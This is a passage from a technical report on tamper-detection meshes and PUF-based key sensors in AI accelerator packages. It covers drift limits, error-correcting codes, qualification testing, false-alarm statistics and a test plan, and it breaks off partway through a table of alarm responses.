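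To prevent this, a designer can set a fixed limit on the total change since enrolment, however slowly it happens. The limit has to allow for all the drift the package can undergo in its life, so it is looser than the everyday threshold. Ageing need not add much to the limit if the mesh ages as little as the capacitive covers did.

Immler and colleagues combine several limits. While the device is running, each difference must stay within a set distance of its value at the last start and not change too much between consecutive readings. The key calculation at each start uses the factory enrolment, which limits the total change over the device's life, so an attacker who worked slowly over many restarts would eventually change the key.

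Both running limits need tuning to the application. At one scan a second, noise alone would require the first limit to be about 1,000 units for single readings, or 300 for averages of ten. An accelerator also heats up after it starts, which could move the largest differences by another 1,200 units between 20 and 100 °C. The monitor could take a new reference once the package is warm, but it would then need another way to check for tampering during the warm-up.

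### Voting among sensors

Petrie and Aarne suggest supplementing a mesh with sensors for radiation, voltage glitches, lasers, temperature and the rate of temperature change. The effect on false alarms depends on how the designer combines the signals. If any one sensor can trigger a lockout, their false-alarm rates add up, but if two must both trigger at about the same time, false alarms from independent causes almost disappear. For example, two sensors that each raise a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of accelerators a year would almost never do so within the same minute by chance.

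Events that trigger both sensors, such as a coolant failure, limit how low the combined false-alarm rate can go. If they cause 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms, the combined rate is 0.005 per cent a year, half the allowance for permanent lockouts.

Requiring sensors to agree also lowers the detection rate. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, a rule that requires two out of two detects only about 90 per cent. A rule that requires two out of three detects about 99 per cent, but only if all three sensors can respond to the same attack. A voltage sensor can't detect drilling, and a light sensor may miss drilling done in the dark. Voting therefore works best among sensors that measure different physical quantities but respond to the same kind of intrusion, such as a resistive mesh and a capacitive mesh over the same area.

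Voting within a mesh, by raising an alarm only when electrodes break in both layers, could reduce false alarms from fatigue cracks. In the capacitive cover, a 0.3-millimetre hole cuts electrodes in both layers, while a fatigue crack may well break only one electrode. However, this rule could miss a 0.2-millimetre hole, which is certain to cut an electrode in one layer but not necessarily in both. The calculation of the cryptographic key would also have to tolerate the 8 or 16 measuring points that a broken electrode disturbs.

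### Placing sensors where strain is low

A designer can put the measuring circuit and its solder joints near the centre of the package, where there is less strain. The mesh must also cover the strained areas, because an attacker might go through any part left uncovered. Using wider wires or a more flexible layout in those areas would be safer than leaving the mesh out, though wider wires would let larger holes go undetected.

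The same problem arises if software ignores the measuring points that drift most. Garb and colleagues reject key-generation methods that select only the most reliable points, because these methods create blind spots. An attacker who knew which points the software ignored could drill there.

### Enrolling again

The best time to enrol the sensor is after soldering and clamping. If the device needs protection in transit, the factory can enrol the sensor before shipping and again after installation. In the key scheme Garb and colleagues chose, the device generates its key from random numbers and stores helper data that link the key to the current state of the cover. A second enrolment therefore needs only new helper data. Immler and colleagues suggest enrolling again in the field if ageing makes it necessary.

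Enrolment must also last long enough to cover every normal operating state. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the same warning about a monitor for a tank-level sensor, which records pairs of tank levels and PUF responses during enrolment.

If the factory can enrol at only one temperature, the middle of the operating range is best. For a range of 20 to 100 °C, enrolling at 60 °C instead of 20 °C halves the largest temperature change, and so roughly halves the largest drift.

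The tank monitor assumes that its sensor is intact during enrolment, as any similar system must. If someone has already tampered with the package, a new enrolment records the damage as normal. The device should therefore compare the new values with the original factory record and reject a change that is too large or confined to one place. Someone must also authorise the enrolment, so the sensor's security depends partly on that decision.

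### The width of a PUF interval

A PUF sensor needs a second kind of rule because it has to produce exactly the same key every time it starts. The combined design that O'Gara and colleagues describe needs both rules.

In the capacitive cover, each enrolled value starts in the middle of its interval. Half the width must therefore cover a noise margin of $y$ standard deviations plus the largest drift $d_E$, which gives a full width of

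$$Q_w = 2y\sigma_N + 2d_E.$$

Immler and colleagues use $y = 3.29$, which covers 99.9 per cent of Gaussian noise. With ten averaged readings, $\sigma_N$ is 39 units, so the noise margin is 257 units wide. Their measured drift of 130 units adds 260, for a total of about 500.

Wider intervals hold less secret information. For values with a Gaussian spread $\sigma$, each measuring point yields approximately $\log_2(4.13\,\sigma/Q_w)$ bits. With the measured spread of 2,241 units, the formula reproduces Immler and colleagues' figures for the first two rows of the table and agrees with their statement that a drift of 400 units leaves more than three bits. The last two rows apply the formula to the larger drift that Garb and colleagues reported at up to 60 °C and to the estimate for 100 °C.

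| Drift allowance (units) | Interval width (units) | Bits per point | Change that stays inside the interval (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 257 | 5.2 | up to 128 |
| 130 | 517 | 4.2 | up to 258 |
| 400 | 1,057 | 3.1 | up to 528 |
| 700 | 1,657 | 2.5 | up to 828 |
| 1,200 | 2,657 | 1.8 | up to 1,328 |

Even the last row leaves about 230 bits across 128 points, enough for a key, but tamper detection suffers more. Immler and colleagues calculate that a hole that disturbs 23 points destroys at least 80 bits of the key, too many for an attacker to guess. With the widest intervals, the same 23 points would hold only about 32 bits, and an attacker could try all four billion or so combinations on an ordinary computer. The hole might also disturb fewer points, since each point's value would have to change more than five times as much to leave its interval.

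Correcting the drift is much cheaper. If a temperature correction removed nine-tenths of the 1,200 units, the intervals could return to about 500 units.

### How error correction can repair an attack

With a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each point, about 12 per cent of starts would have at least one wrong symbol among the 128. A designer could avoid this by widening the intervals alone. *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions* (Immler and Uppund, 2019) gives the necessary noise margin as about 5.4 standard deviations for a failure rate of around one in a million. A direct calculation for 128 points gives 5.8. The usual alternative is to use narrower intervals and repair the occasional wrong symbol with an error-correcting code.

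The code corrects symbols regardless of what changed them. If it can correct ten wrong points to allow for heat, it can also correct the eight disturbed by a repaired 0.3-millimetre hole. Immler and colleagues note that an attacker would therefore work at the enrolment temperature, where drift uses none of the code's capacity to correct errors.

Many codes also ignore the size of a change. A Reed–Solomon code, a standard type that works on whole symbols, counts one error whether a point has moved across the full range or barely crossed into the next interval. Converting the symbols to bits doesn't solve this. Designers often use a Gray code, in which neighbouring intervals differ by a single bit, but in a typical Gray code the first and last intervals also differ by a single bit, so the largest possible change can flip no more bits than the smallest.

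#### Limited-magnitude codes

Immler and Uppund propose a code that corrects only small changes. If it accepts a shift of one interval, it will correct a point that moves to a neighbouring interval. If any point moves further, the key calculation fails, even if no other point has changed. The largest shift that can go unnoticed at one point is then one and a half intervals, instead of the whole range.

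Immler and Uppund's tests used measurements from an older PUF, a protective coating on a chip. With 128 points, the new code yielded 319 secret bits, compared with at most 267 for wide intervals without error correction. The intervals in this version of the code were 4.2 noise standard deviations wide, so the largest shift that could go undetected at one point would be 6.3 standard deviations, slightly more than the 5.4 allowed by wide intervals. Across the whole device, however, they find the new code almost twice as sensitive, because it allows only a limited number of points to shift that far.

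Another option is to use an ordinary error-correcting code and check afterwards how large its corrections were. This is riskier because the device would recover the correct key before deciding whether to discard it.

For an accelerator, a limited-magnitude code is useful only if compensation has already removed most of the drift. Immler and Uppund assume that it has, and model the remaining error as Gaussian noise. If heat moved even one point by two intervals, the code would treat the shift as tampering and the accelerator would fail to start.

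#### Wiretap codes

Wiretap codes were designed for sending a message to one listener while an eavesdropper receives a worse copy. Garb and colleagues apply them to the cover. The intact device, affected only by noise and temperature, is the intended listener. The attacker is the eavesdropper, whose copy is worse because drilling has destroyed some of the points.

The design uses a polar code, which combines the 128 symbols into 128 new positions that range from very reliable to almost useless. Simulations estimate how often the intact device and the attacker would each decode a position wrongly. Positions that neither can read hold a fixed value, and positions that both can read hold random filler. The secret relies on the positions that the intact device can read and the attacker can't.

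In this design, greater reliability means less security. With eight intervals, accepting a 5 per cent error rate in the chosen positions gives an estimated 163 bits of security against the attacker. Requiring an error rate of one in a million leaves fewer usable positions and lowers the estimate to 100 bits. In simulations at 20 °C, the complete key then failed in about four of every million starts with a simple decoder, and in one per million with a decoder that tracks eight possible answers at once.

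### The bounds of Maringer and Hiller

Maringer and Hiller show that the security claim of 100 bits can't be right. A hole destroys 23 of the 128 points, and with eight intervals each point holds three bits, so the attacker is missing at most 69 bits. They also prove that any scheme of this kind would need at least 389 points to reach 100 bits with a failure rate of one in a million, unless its public helper data leak part of the secret.

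The table gives two limits for 128-bit security, calculated for a failure rate of one in a million and an attacker who taps the digital signal after drilling. No code can meet the target below the lower limit, while a suitable code exists above the upper one, though someone still has to construct it.

| Intervals per point | Points needed if drilling destroys 18% | Points needed if drilling destroys 10% |
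|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 1,038; 1,938 suffice | at least 1,902; 3,645 suffice |
| 4 | at least 606; 1,399 suffice | at least 1,117; 2,664 suffice |
| 8 | at least 459; 1,508 suffice | at least 850; 3,178 suffice |
| 16 | at least 420; 2,194 suffice | at least 779; 5,502 suffice |

Better reliability against random noise requires very few extra points. With four intervals and 18 per cent destruction, reducing the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion raises the sufficient number of points from 1,399 to 1,400. Four wide intervals should also suit a package that drifts, because a value near the middle of the range could move by roughly 700 units before it gave a wrong symbol. The bounds allow only for noise, so a design that also had to tolerate drift might need more points.

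The number of points is a bigger obstacle. A sensor with 1,400 points would need about 53 electrodes in each layer instead of 16, in a package smaller than the original cover. Maringer and Hiller expect that thinner wires could make this possible, but thinner wires are probably more prone to cracks and corrosion.

A finer grid could also reduce the share of points that one hole destroys. If a hole still cut one electrode in each layer, it would disturb only about 6 per cent of 1,400 points. In the table, the requirement nearly doubles when the share falls from 18 to 10 per cent, so the designer would have to arrange the wires such that a small hole cuts several electrodes at once.

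### Failed starts over five years

A key-failure rate of one in a million sounds very low, but it applies to every start. An accelerator that starts once a day does so about 1,826 times in five years. Its chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1826} \approx 0.18\%,$$

which is about 180 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000. If each failure locks the accelerator permanently, this is more than three times the limit of 0.05 per cent from all causes. At one in a billion, the expected number is 0.2, so most fleets of this size would have none.

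Retries can achieve nearly the same result without a better code. If noise caused the first failure, a second attempt has the same one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is one in a trillion. But if drift caused it, an immediate retry will probably fail too. If a tenth of the failures persist, retries would reduce the 180 lockouts to about 18. Waiting for the package to approach its enrolment temperature before retrying should reduce them further.

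Retries conflict with the assumptions behind some security results. Immler and Uppund recommend that a device disable itself permanently after a decoding failure, for example by blowing fuses. Maringer and Hiller assume that an attacker who taps the digital signal gets only one measurement, because the device then detects the damage and shuts down. If retries allow several measurements, the attacker can average them to remove noise. Wide intervals limit this advantage because noise seldom changes the symbol. A designer can also cap the number of attempts and keep the continuity check active during each one, so an unrepaired hole still stops the device at the first start.

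## Testing that false alarms are rare enough

Standard qualification tests are far too small to show that false lockouts are rare enough. If none of 231 packages raises a false alarm, the manufacturer can be 90 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. That is 20 times the five-year limit of 0.05 per cent for permanent lockouts. To learn more, the manufacturer can measure how close each sensor came to an alarm, test some packages for several lifetimes, and run a pilot fleet in which alarms don't disable anything.

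The tests also need different procedures. Engineers usually check a component after each stress, once it has cooled, and by then most false alarms caused by heat would have ended.

### The standard component tests

Chipmakers usually start with a baseline set of tests from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. The current edition is *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025). The 2009 edition calls for running 77 units from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours with the silicon at 125 °C or more, and storing another 25 from each lot for 1,000 hours at 150 °C. No unit may fail in either test. The manufacturer may use a third as many units for a single unique and expensive component, which an accelerator package could be.

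The table gives common conditions for the main tests, though manufacturers can choose among several options.

| Test | Common conditions | Change for a tamper sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture and soldering | 96 hours at 30 °C and 60% humidity (level 4), then three passes at up to 260 °C | record the shift, then enrol |
| Temperature cycling | −40 to 125 °C, about 1,000 cycles | read the mesh throughout |
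| Power cycling | the dies heat the package from inside | copy the load patterns of real jobs |
| Humidity with voltage | 85% humidity, for 1,000 hours at 85 °C or 96 hours at 130 °C | apply the monitor's own voltages |
| High-temperature storage | 150 °C for 1,000 hours, no power | take some readings before cooling |
| High-temperature operation | 125 °C for 1,000 hours | keep the monitor running |
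| Warpage | 25 to 260 °C, package loose | repeat on the board, clamped, at 20 to 100 °C |

Moisture preconditioning reproduces what a package goes through before service, when it absorbs water from factory air and then passes through the soldering oven. *J-STD-020F* (2023) is the standard for classifying packages by their sensitivity to moisture and soldering heat. Most of the other tests follow preconditioning so that they start with packages in a realistic state.

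*Temperature Cycling* (2023) describes tests that either heat and cool one chamber or move the parts between two or three chambers. If the chamber holds each temperature long enough for the whole package to reach it, the test doesn't reproduce the temperature difference between a hot die and a cooler rim.

Power cycling includes that difference. JEDEC's *Power Cycling* (2023) covers on-off cycles, standby cycles and short "mini cycles", and allows test samples to have heaters instead of working chips. JEDEC's *Power and Temperature Cycling* (2020) covers switching the power on and off while the chamber moves between hot and cold.

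The humidity test needs an applied voltage because voltage drives much of the corrosion. *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* advises testers to keep power dissipation low, since a warm chip dries out, and to spread the voltage differences across the chip. A tamper mesh suits these conditions because the monitor can run while the compute dies stay off. The same document warns that moisture lowers the temperature at which moulding compound softens, and that testing above this temperature can cause failures unrelated to ordinary damp heat. For a polymer foil, 1,000 hours at 85 °C is therefore a safer choice than 96 hours at 130 °C.

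Engineers commonly measure warpage by shining light through a fine grating onto the package as it heats up and calculating the height of its surface from the shadow pattern. For a tamper sensor, they should repeat the measurement at the temperatures the package reaches during enrolment and at full load, with the cooling plate in place.

### Changes for a tamper sensor

An old version of JEDEC's storage test, *Test Method A103-A*, gave engineers up to 96 hours to measure parts after taking them out of the oven. By then, a copper mesh whose resistance had risen by half in the heat would look normal again, and a cracked wire might have reconnected. Testers therefore need to arm the sensor during the stress and log its raw readings as well as its alarms. They should take readings at both temperature extremes and during the ramps between them, when the package is least evenly heated. If the sensor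 is a PUF, it should also derive its key at each extreme.

Test chambers change temperature much more slowly than an accelerator can heat itself. Aspandiar, Wertin and colleagues explain that IPC-9701B, the industry standard for testing solder joints on boards, limits the rate of temperature change to 20 °C a minute because faster changes can cause other kinds of failure. After a jump in load, an accelerator's dies could briefly heat at nearly 500 °C a second, about 1,500 times faster. To reproduce this, testers have to switch the dies between idle and full power, including patterns where only some dies are busy.

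The sensor should also be in a complete assembly during testing. JEDEC's 2022 edition covers devices not yet soldered to a board, and refers readers to a separate guide, JEP150A (2023), for assembled ones. An accelerator's assembly also needs its cooling plate. Testers can clamp some plates at the lowest permitted pressure and some at the highest, and refit a few partway through. They should enrol each sensor only once, at the same point as the factory will, because a second enrolment during the test would hide the drift they want to measure.

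A package that computes correctly but raises a tamper alarm must count as a failure. JEDEC's 2009 edition counts a unit as failed if it no longer meets its own specification, so the manufacturer only has to include the absence of false alarms in that specification. JEDEC also discounts failures whose cause has nothing to do with the test conditions. This exception is risky for tamper sensors, because the test should find alarms with no obvious cause. Testers should discount an alarm only if they can show what caused it, such as a broken cable in the chamber.

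A dead sensor raises no false alarms, so testers also have to drill or probe some packages after the stress tests. According to JEDEC's sampling table, 45 attacks with no misses are enough to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the sensor misses fewer than 5 per cent of attacks of that kind.

### Environmental rules in security certification

Hardware security modules must pass a separate set of tests to be certified. In the United States, the rules are in NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, which builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The environmental rules require that extreme temperatures and voltages not compromise the module's security, but they don't require the module to keep working.

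A module can meet this requirement in two ways. With environmental failure protection, circuits in the module detect an abnormal temperature or voltage and either shut the module down or erase its keys. With environmental failure testing, a laboratory takes the module outside its normal temperature and voltage ranges and checks that it stays secure. atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024) explains that either method is enough for Level 3, the second-highest level. Level 4 requires the protection circuits and defences against faults induced by an attacker.

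ISO/IEC published a third edition of 19790 in February 2025, but FIPS 140-3 is based on the 2012 edition. The companion test standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), has separate clauses on protection features and testing procedures. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance on environmental testing dated 20 November 2026, which a manufacturer should read before settling its plan. FIPS 140-2 is no longer an option for new products, and its last active certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*.

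IBM's 4769, a security module on a plug-in card, shows how a Level 4 product responds to extremes. IBM (2021) gives these limits, under the older standard:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0 °C or above 83 °C | the card stays in reset until the temperature recovers, and keeps its keys |
| Below −38 °C or above 90 °C | the card erases its keys and never works again |
| Break or short in the mesh | the same permanent response |
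| Battery below 2.4 volts | the same permanent response |

The temperature limits have tolerances of two or three degrees, so one card might reset at 85 °C while another destroys its keys at 88 °C. IBM also lists overly rapid temperature change as a cause of the permanent response.

In an accelerator whose dies average 75 to 100 °C, these limits would keep many healthy packages in reset most of the time and permanently lock the hottest ones on their first day. A rate-of-change limit would also have to tolerate sudden changes in load.

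Certification is almost no evidence that false alarms are rare. A security laboratory has little reason to count alarms that occur too early, because the keys are safe either way. The two kinds of test can also give opposite results for the same event: a card that erases its keys at 91 °C has met the security requirement, but an accelerator rated for 100 °C that does the same has failed as a product.

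The conflict also affects the stress tests. Standard temperature cycling from −40 to 125 °C would probably make every armed IBM card destroy its keys in the first cycle. For an accelerator, testers could leave all alarms on within the rated range, perhaps −20 to 105 °C. When they go beyond that range to speed up wear, they should switch off the temperature alarm but keep monitoring the mesh.

Designers can satisfy both aims to some extent, because certifiers accept either shutting down or erasing the keys. An accelerator could pause when it gets too hot and resume after it cools. The test would then check that the sensor never raises an alarm below 105 °C and that the package always enters a safe state by some higher temperature, such as 115 °C. The gap between the two temperatures has to cover the thermometer's error.

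From January 2027, NIST will require manufacturers to evaluate the physical noise sources in random number generators at more than one operating condition. A similar rule for tamper sensors could require manufacturers to report false alarms as well as missed attacks.

### Converting test time into years of service

Qualification tests use higher temperatures and larger temperature swings than a package is exposed to in service, so that a few weeks of testing can represent years of use. The conversion from test time to service time depends on constants that differ between materials and failure mechanisms. A manufacturer that uses constants from another product can easily get the equivalent service time wrong by a factor of ten.

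#### Temperature swings

For wear from repeated heating and cooling, engineers use the Coffin–Manson formula:

$$N_{\text{use}} = N_{\text{test}}\left(\frac{\Delta T_{\text{test}}}{\Delta T_{\text{use}}}\right)^{m},$$

where $N$ is the number of cycles and $\Delta T$ is the size of each temperature swing. The exponent $m$ is about 2 for many solders and about 4 for some harder metals. It can be higher still for brittle materials.

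In a test between −40 and 125 °C, the temperature swings by 165 degrees. If it swings by 60 degrees in service, the ratio is 2.75, and each test cycle represents about 7.6 service cycles with an exponent of 2 or about 57 with an exponent of 4.

| Swing in service | 1,000 test cycles stand for, if $m = 2$ | 1,000 test cycles stand for, if $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 7,600 | 57,000 |
| 40 °C | 17,000 | 290,000 |

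With either exponent, the usual 1,000 test cycles are enough to cover cold starts, which probably number no more than 250 in five years. The choice of exponent matters for a package that works on the largest training jobs, which could stop and restart up to 150,000 times, with temperature swings of roughly 40 degrees. The 1,000 cycles would cover these swings only if the exponent were at least 3.5. With an exponent of 2, the test would need about 8,800 cycles, which would take more than seven months at the maximum ramp of 20 °C a minute with 10-minute pauses at each extreme.

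The manufacturer can estimate the exponent by cycling two groups of packages through swings of different sizes until their mesh wires break. If halving the swing makes the wires last four times as many cycles, the exponent is 2, and if it makes them last 16 times as many, the exponent is 4. Solder joints and mesh wires need separate estimates.

Power cycling can avoid this formula. The dies heat and cool so quickly that a tester could run one realistic temperature swing a minute and complete 150,000 in 104 days. But solder has less time to creep in such short cycles, and the substrate may not reach its full temperature, so some packages should go through slower cycles as a check.

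#### Steady heat

The Arrhenius formula describes how heat speeds up ageing:

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

Here $A$ is the acceleration factor, $E_a$ is the activation energy (a measure of how strongly the process depends on temperature), $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. In an example from JEDEC's 2009 edition, with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a test at 125 °C speeds up ageing 78.6 times compared with service at 55 °C. At that rate, 1,000 hours of testing represent about nine years of service.

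Accelerators run much hotter than that, so the same test covers far less of their life. The table keeps the activation energy at 0.7.

| Temperature in service | 1,000 hours at 125 °C stand for | Test time needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 9 years | 560 hours |
| 75 °C | 2.1 years | 2,300 hours |
| 85 °C | 1.1 years | 4,500 hours |
| 100 °C | 5 months | 11,200 hours |

The standard 1,000-hour test represents little more than a year for a sensor at 85 °C. Storage at 150 °C for the same time would represent 3.7 years, but many polymers soften below that temperature and age differently. JEDEC warns that excessive heat can introduce new failure mechanisms and suppress others. A longer test at a lower temperature is therefore better evidence for a polymer mesh.

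#### Humidity

Peck's formula adds a term for relative humidity, $RH$, to the Arrhenius formula:

$$A = \left(\frac{RH_{\text{test}}}{RH_{\text{use}}}\right)^{n}\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

The exponent $n$ is often about 3 for corrosion in plastic packages. With this value and an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 per cent relative humidity are equivalent to about 20 years at 30 °C and 60 per cent. The shorter test at 130 °C is equivalent to about 24 years. A working package is even drier, because warming air lowers its relative humidity. Air at 25 °C and 50 per cent relative humidity falls to less than 3 per cent when heated to 85 °C.

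The standard humidity test is therefore long enough to cover corrosion in ordinary air, provided the mesh is at its normal voltage. The formula doesn't apply if coolant leaks or water condenses on the package. It also doesn't cover reversible drift, such as the rise in a capacitive reading when a polymer absorbs water, so testers have to observe that drift directly.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose that each package has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm during the test. The chance that $n$ packages all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If all of them do pass, the highest rate that is still plausible at 90 per cent confidence is

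$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.1^{1/n} \approx \frac{2.3}{n}.$$

For three lots of 77 packages, this gives 2.3/231, or about 1 per cent. For the smaller sample of 77 packages in total that JEDEC allows for an expensive component, it is about 3 per cent. The table shows how many packages a manufacturer must test to demonstrate lower rates, depending on how many false alarms occur.

| Rate to demonstrate | No false alarms | One false alarm | Two false alarms |
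|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 389 | 532 |
| 0.05% | 4,600 | 7,800 | 10,600 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 39,000 | 53,000 |

The permanent limit is 0.01 per cent a year, so a test that represents one year of service needs 23,000 packages. If the test represents a five-year life, the limit is 0.05 per cent and it needs only 4,600. At $70,000 each, 4,600 packages would cost about $320 million and 23,000 would cost $1.6 billion. No manufacturer is likely to spend that much on a qualification test.

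A small test also fails to separate good designs from bad ones. A design in which 0.5 per cent of packages would raise a false alarm over five years, ten times the limit, still has a 31 per cent chance of passing a test of 231 packages. The large test, however, would reject many good designs. A design with a lifetime rate of 0.01 per cent, a fifth of the limit, has a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm among 4,600 packages. Manufacturers should therefore decide in advance how many more packages they will test if one alarm occurs.

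Dummy packages can reduce the cost of testing. Since JEDEC allows heaters in power cycling, a manufacturer could replace the compute dies and memory with blank silicon and heaters but keep the real mesh and measuring circuit. The dummies must come from the same production line and go through the same assembly steps as the product. They can't reproduce the electrical interference from a 1,500-ampere supply, so the test still needs some working accelerators.

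The number of production lots tested matters as well as the number of packages. In MediaTek's tests, most of the packages that cracked had unusually short solder bumps. If a fault like this affects one production lot in 20, a sample from three lots will miss it 86 per cent of the time, however many packages are tested from each lot.

JEDEC lets manufacturers pool results from similar products made by the same process. In its example, a manufacturer that needs to show no failures in 230 units can instead show no more than three in 700. For tamper sensors, the pooled products would all need the same mesh, measuring circuit, assembly process and alarm rule, because a change to any of them could alter the false-alarm rate without affecting ordinary reliability.

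### Margins and longer tests

Recording only whether each sensor passed or failed discards most of the information in a test. Two sensors can both pass even if one drifted a tenth of the way to its threshold and the other nine-tenths. If testers record each sensor's largest drift, they can estimate how many sensors in a much larger group would cross the threshold.

Suppose that the largest drifts have an average of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and follow a bell curve. With 231 packages, the manufacturer can be 90 per cent confident of a rate below 0.05 per cent if

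$$\bar{d} + 3.5\,s < T,$$

where $T$ is the alarm threshold. For example, an average of 300 units and a standard deviation of 60 would require a threshold above 510 units. For a rate of 0.01 per cent, the factor rises from 3.5 to about 4.0. A pass-or-fail test would need 20 to 100 times as many packages to reach the same conclusions.

This method is weak because it relies on the bell curve. The largest value among 231 packages will usually be less than three standard deviations above the average, so the test provides no direct evidence about behaviour at 3.5. A few packages with loose joints or tiny cracks could drift much further than the rest. Testers should physically examine every outlier, not just remove it from the calculation. The method works for gradual drift but not for a continuity mesh, which gives a normal reading until a wire breaks.

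For broken wires, a longer test is more useful. Engineers often describe wear with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of units that have failed by time $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}.$$

In a Weibull distribution of failure times, the scale $\eta$ is the time by which 63 per cent of units have failed. The shape $\beta$ is above 1 if failures become more common with age and below 1 if most come from early defects. A guideline from IEC (2021), the international standards body for electrical technology, uses this distribution to calculate sample sizes and test conditions.

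If all $n$ packages survive $L$ service lifetimes, the demonstrated failure rate for one lifetime is about $2.3/(nL^{\beta})$. The table shows how many packages are needed to demonstrate a rate of 0.05 per cent.

| Type of failure | One lifetime | Two lifetimes | Three lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early defects ($\beta = 0.5$) | 4,600 | 3,300 | 2,700 |
| Constant rate ($\beta = 1$) | 4,600 | 2,300 | 1,500 |
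| Wear ($\beta = 3$) | 4,600 | 580 | 170 |

If wear is the only cause of broken wires, 170 packages that survive three lifetimes are as good evidence of reliability as 4,600 that survive one. The manufacturer can find the shape of the failure distribution by continuing to cycle some packages until they fail. Longer tests do much less to rule out early defects, so the manufacturer also needs to test many packages from many production runs.

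### Silent operation in a pilot fleet

A pilot fleet can test sensors in larger numbers than a laboratory can. The accelerators do ordinary work while their sensors take readings and apply the real alarm rule. Alarms go into a log but don't disable anything, so the only harm from a false alarm is the time spent investigating it.

The limit on false alarms that cause reversible lockouts is 0.05 per cent a year. Showing that the rate is below this limit requires about 4,600 accelerator-years without a false alarm, which takes five and a half months with 10,000 accelerators. For permanent lockouts, the limit is 0.01 per cent a year, and the test requires about 23,000 accelerator-years without a false alarm. This takes 2.3 years with 10,000 accelerators, or 12 weeks with 100,000.

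Such a fleet can also reveal small errors in the noise estimate. At one reading a second, 10,000 accelerators take about 158 billion readings in six months. If the alarm threshold is 7.1 standard deviations from normal, the fleet would probably produce no false alarms in that time with a correct noise estimate, but should produce about nine if the designer underestimated the noise by 10 per cent.

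The log should contain raw readings, temperatures and load as well as alarms, so that engineers can try other alarm rules on the same data. They should choose the rule using some of the accelerators and test it on the rest. Otherwise, the rule could raise no false alarms in the test but many in the next fleet.

A new fleet can't show how sensors behave in their fifth year. It may also not encounter rare conditions that affect many accelerators at once, such as a coolant failure, particularly if they are all in one building. Several sites with different climates and cooling systems would be better than one large site, and the pilot should include at least one summer.

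Engineers also need a way to tell whether an alarm in the pilot was false. They can limit access to the machines, record every maintenance visit, and open some of the packages that raised alarms. If they find no sign of intrusion, they should count the alarm as false. The silent mode is a security risk because an attacker who turned it on would disable the protection. The manufacturer should block this mode permanently, for instance with a fuse, before an accelerator enters protected service.

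Operators could reach 23,000 accelerator-years sooner by pooling their logs. They would need to report the number of accelerators and hours of service, including for accelerators that they removed or that stopped reporting, and record the cause of each alarm in the same way. IBM, for example, lists a reset by the host computer among the triggers for its card's temporary tamper response, so a count of all these responses would mix ordinary restarts with overheating. Records from existing security modules would help show how often batteries and measuring circuits fail, but most of those modules run much cooler than accelerators.

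### A test plan

The plan below is for a package rated from −20 to 105 °C, with an average working temperature of 85 °C and up to 150,000 job-related temperature swings in five years. The figures are a starting point, and a manufacturer would have to adjust them after measuring its own package.

| Stage | Packages | Conditions | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | all | moisture, three soldering passes, clamping | every sensor enrols |
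| Margin | 231, from at least three lots | −20 to 105 °C, sudden load changes, refitted cooling plates | no alarms; average largest drift plus 3.5 standard deviations stays below the threshold |
| Power cycling | 231 | 450,000 one-minute cycles (three lifetimes) | no alarms or broken wires |
| Temperature cycling | 77 | −40 to 125 °C, with the temperature alarm off | no broken wires in 1,000 cycles; then continue until wires break |
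| Humidity | 75 | 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, with the monitor on | no alarms |
| Hot operation | 231 | 4,500 hours at 125 °C, with the temperature alarm off | lasting drift stays within the designer's allowance |
| Detection | 45 from the earlier stages | the smallest attack in the specification, at hot and cold extremes | no misses |
| Silent pilot | 10,000 accelerators | six months of ordinary work at several sites | no false alarms |

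Power cycling is the longest laboratory stage, at about 10 months, but most of the other stages can run at the same time. Dummy packages would be good enough for the temperature cycling and humidity stages. The margin stage needs at least some working accelerators because it has to include electrical noise.

The manufacturer should fix the alarm rule before the margin stage begins. If it raises a threshold after an alarm, it has to repeat the detection stage and check the new rule on packages it didn't use to choose that rule. It can try the new rule on old logs to see whether it looks promising, but only fresh data should count towards the 4,600 accelerator-years.

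Six months without a false alarm would support turning on reversible lockouts. Permanent lockouts should wait for 23,000 accelerator-years without one, and even then the evidence would come mainly from young packages. To get some warning of wear, the manufacturer can keep cycling a few hundred packages in the laboratory at several times the normal rate, so that they are always more worn than the oldest accelerators in service. If wires in the laboratory packages start to break, operators can retire or re-inspect the fleet before the sensors in service fail.

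## Responding to an alarm without losing the accelerator

A false alarm doesn't have to destroy the accelerator. The package can erase its working keys within milliseconds, stop computing and stay suspended until someone finds the cause. If the package is intact, it can then resume computing. This approach suits most alarms, but it is weaker against an owner who openly keeps a suspended accelerator and works on it for months. This threat is the main argument for destroying the chip instead.

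### Six possible responses

The speed of response needed depends on what an attacker could take. Someone who reaches a secret key can copy it at once, so the circuit has to erase the key immediately. Cutting off computing power is less urgent, because an attacker who keeps one accelerator running for an extra day gains only one day of its work.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker gains |
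|---|---|---|
| Log and report | a few minutes of staff time | full use of the chip, and time to reach the keys |
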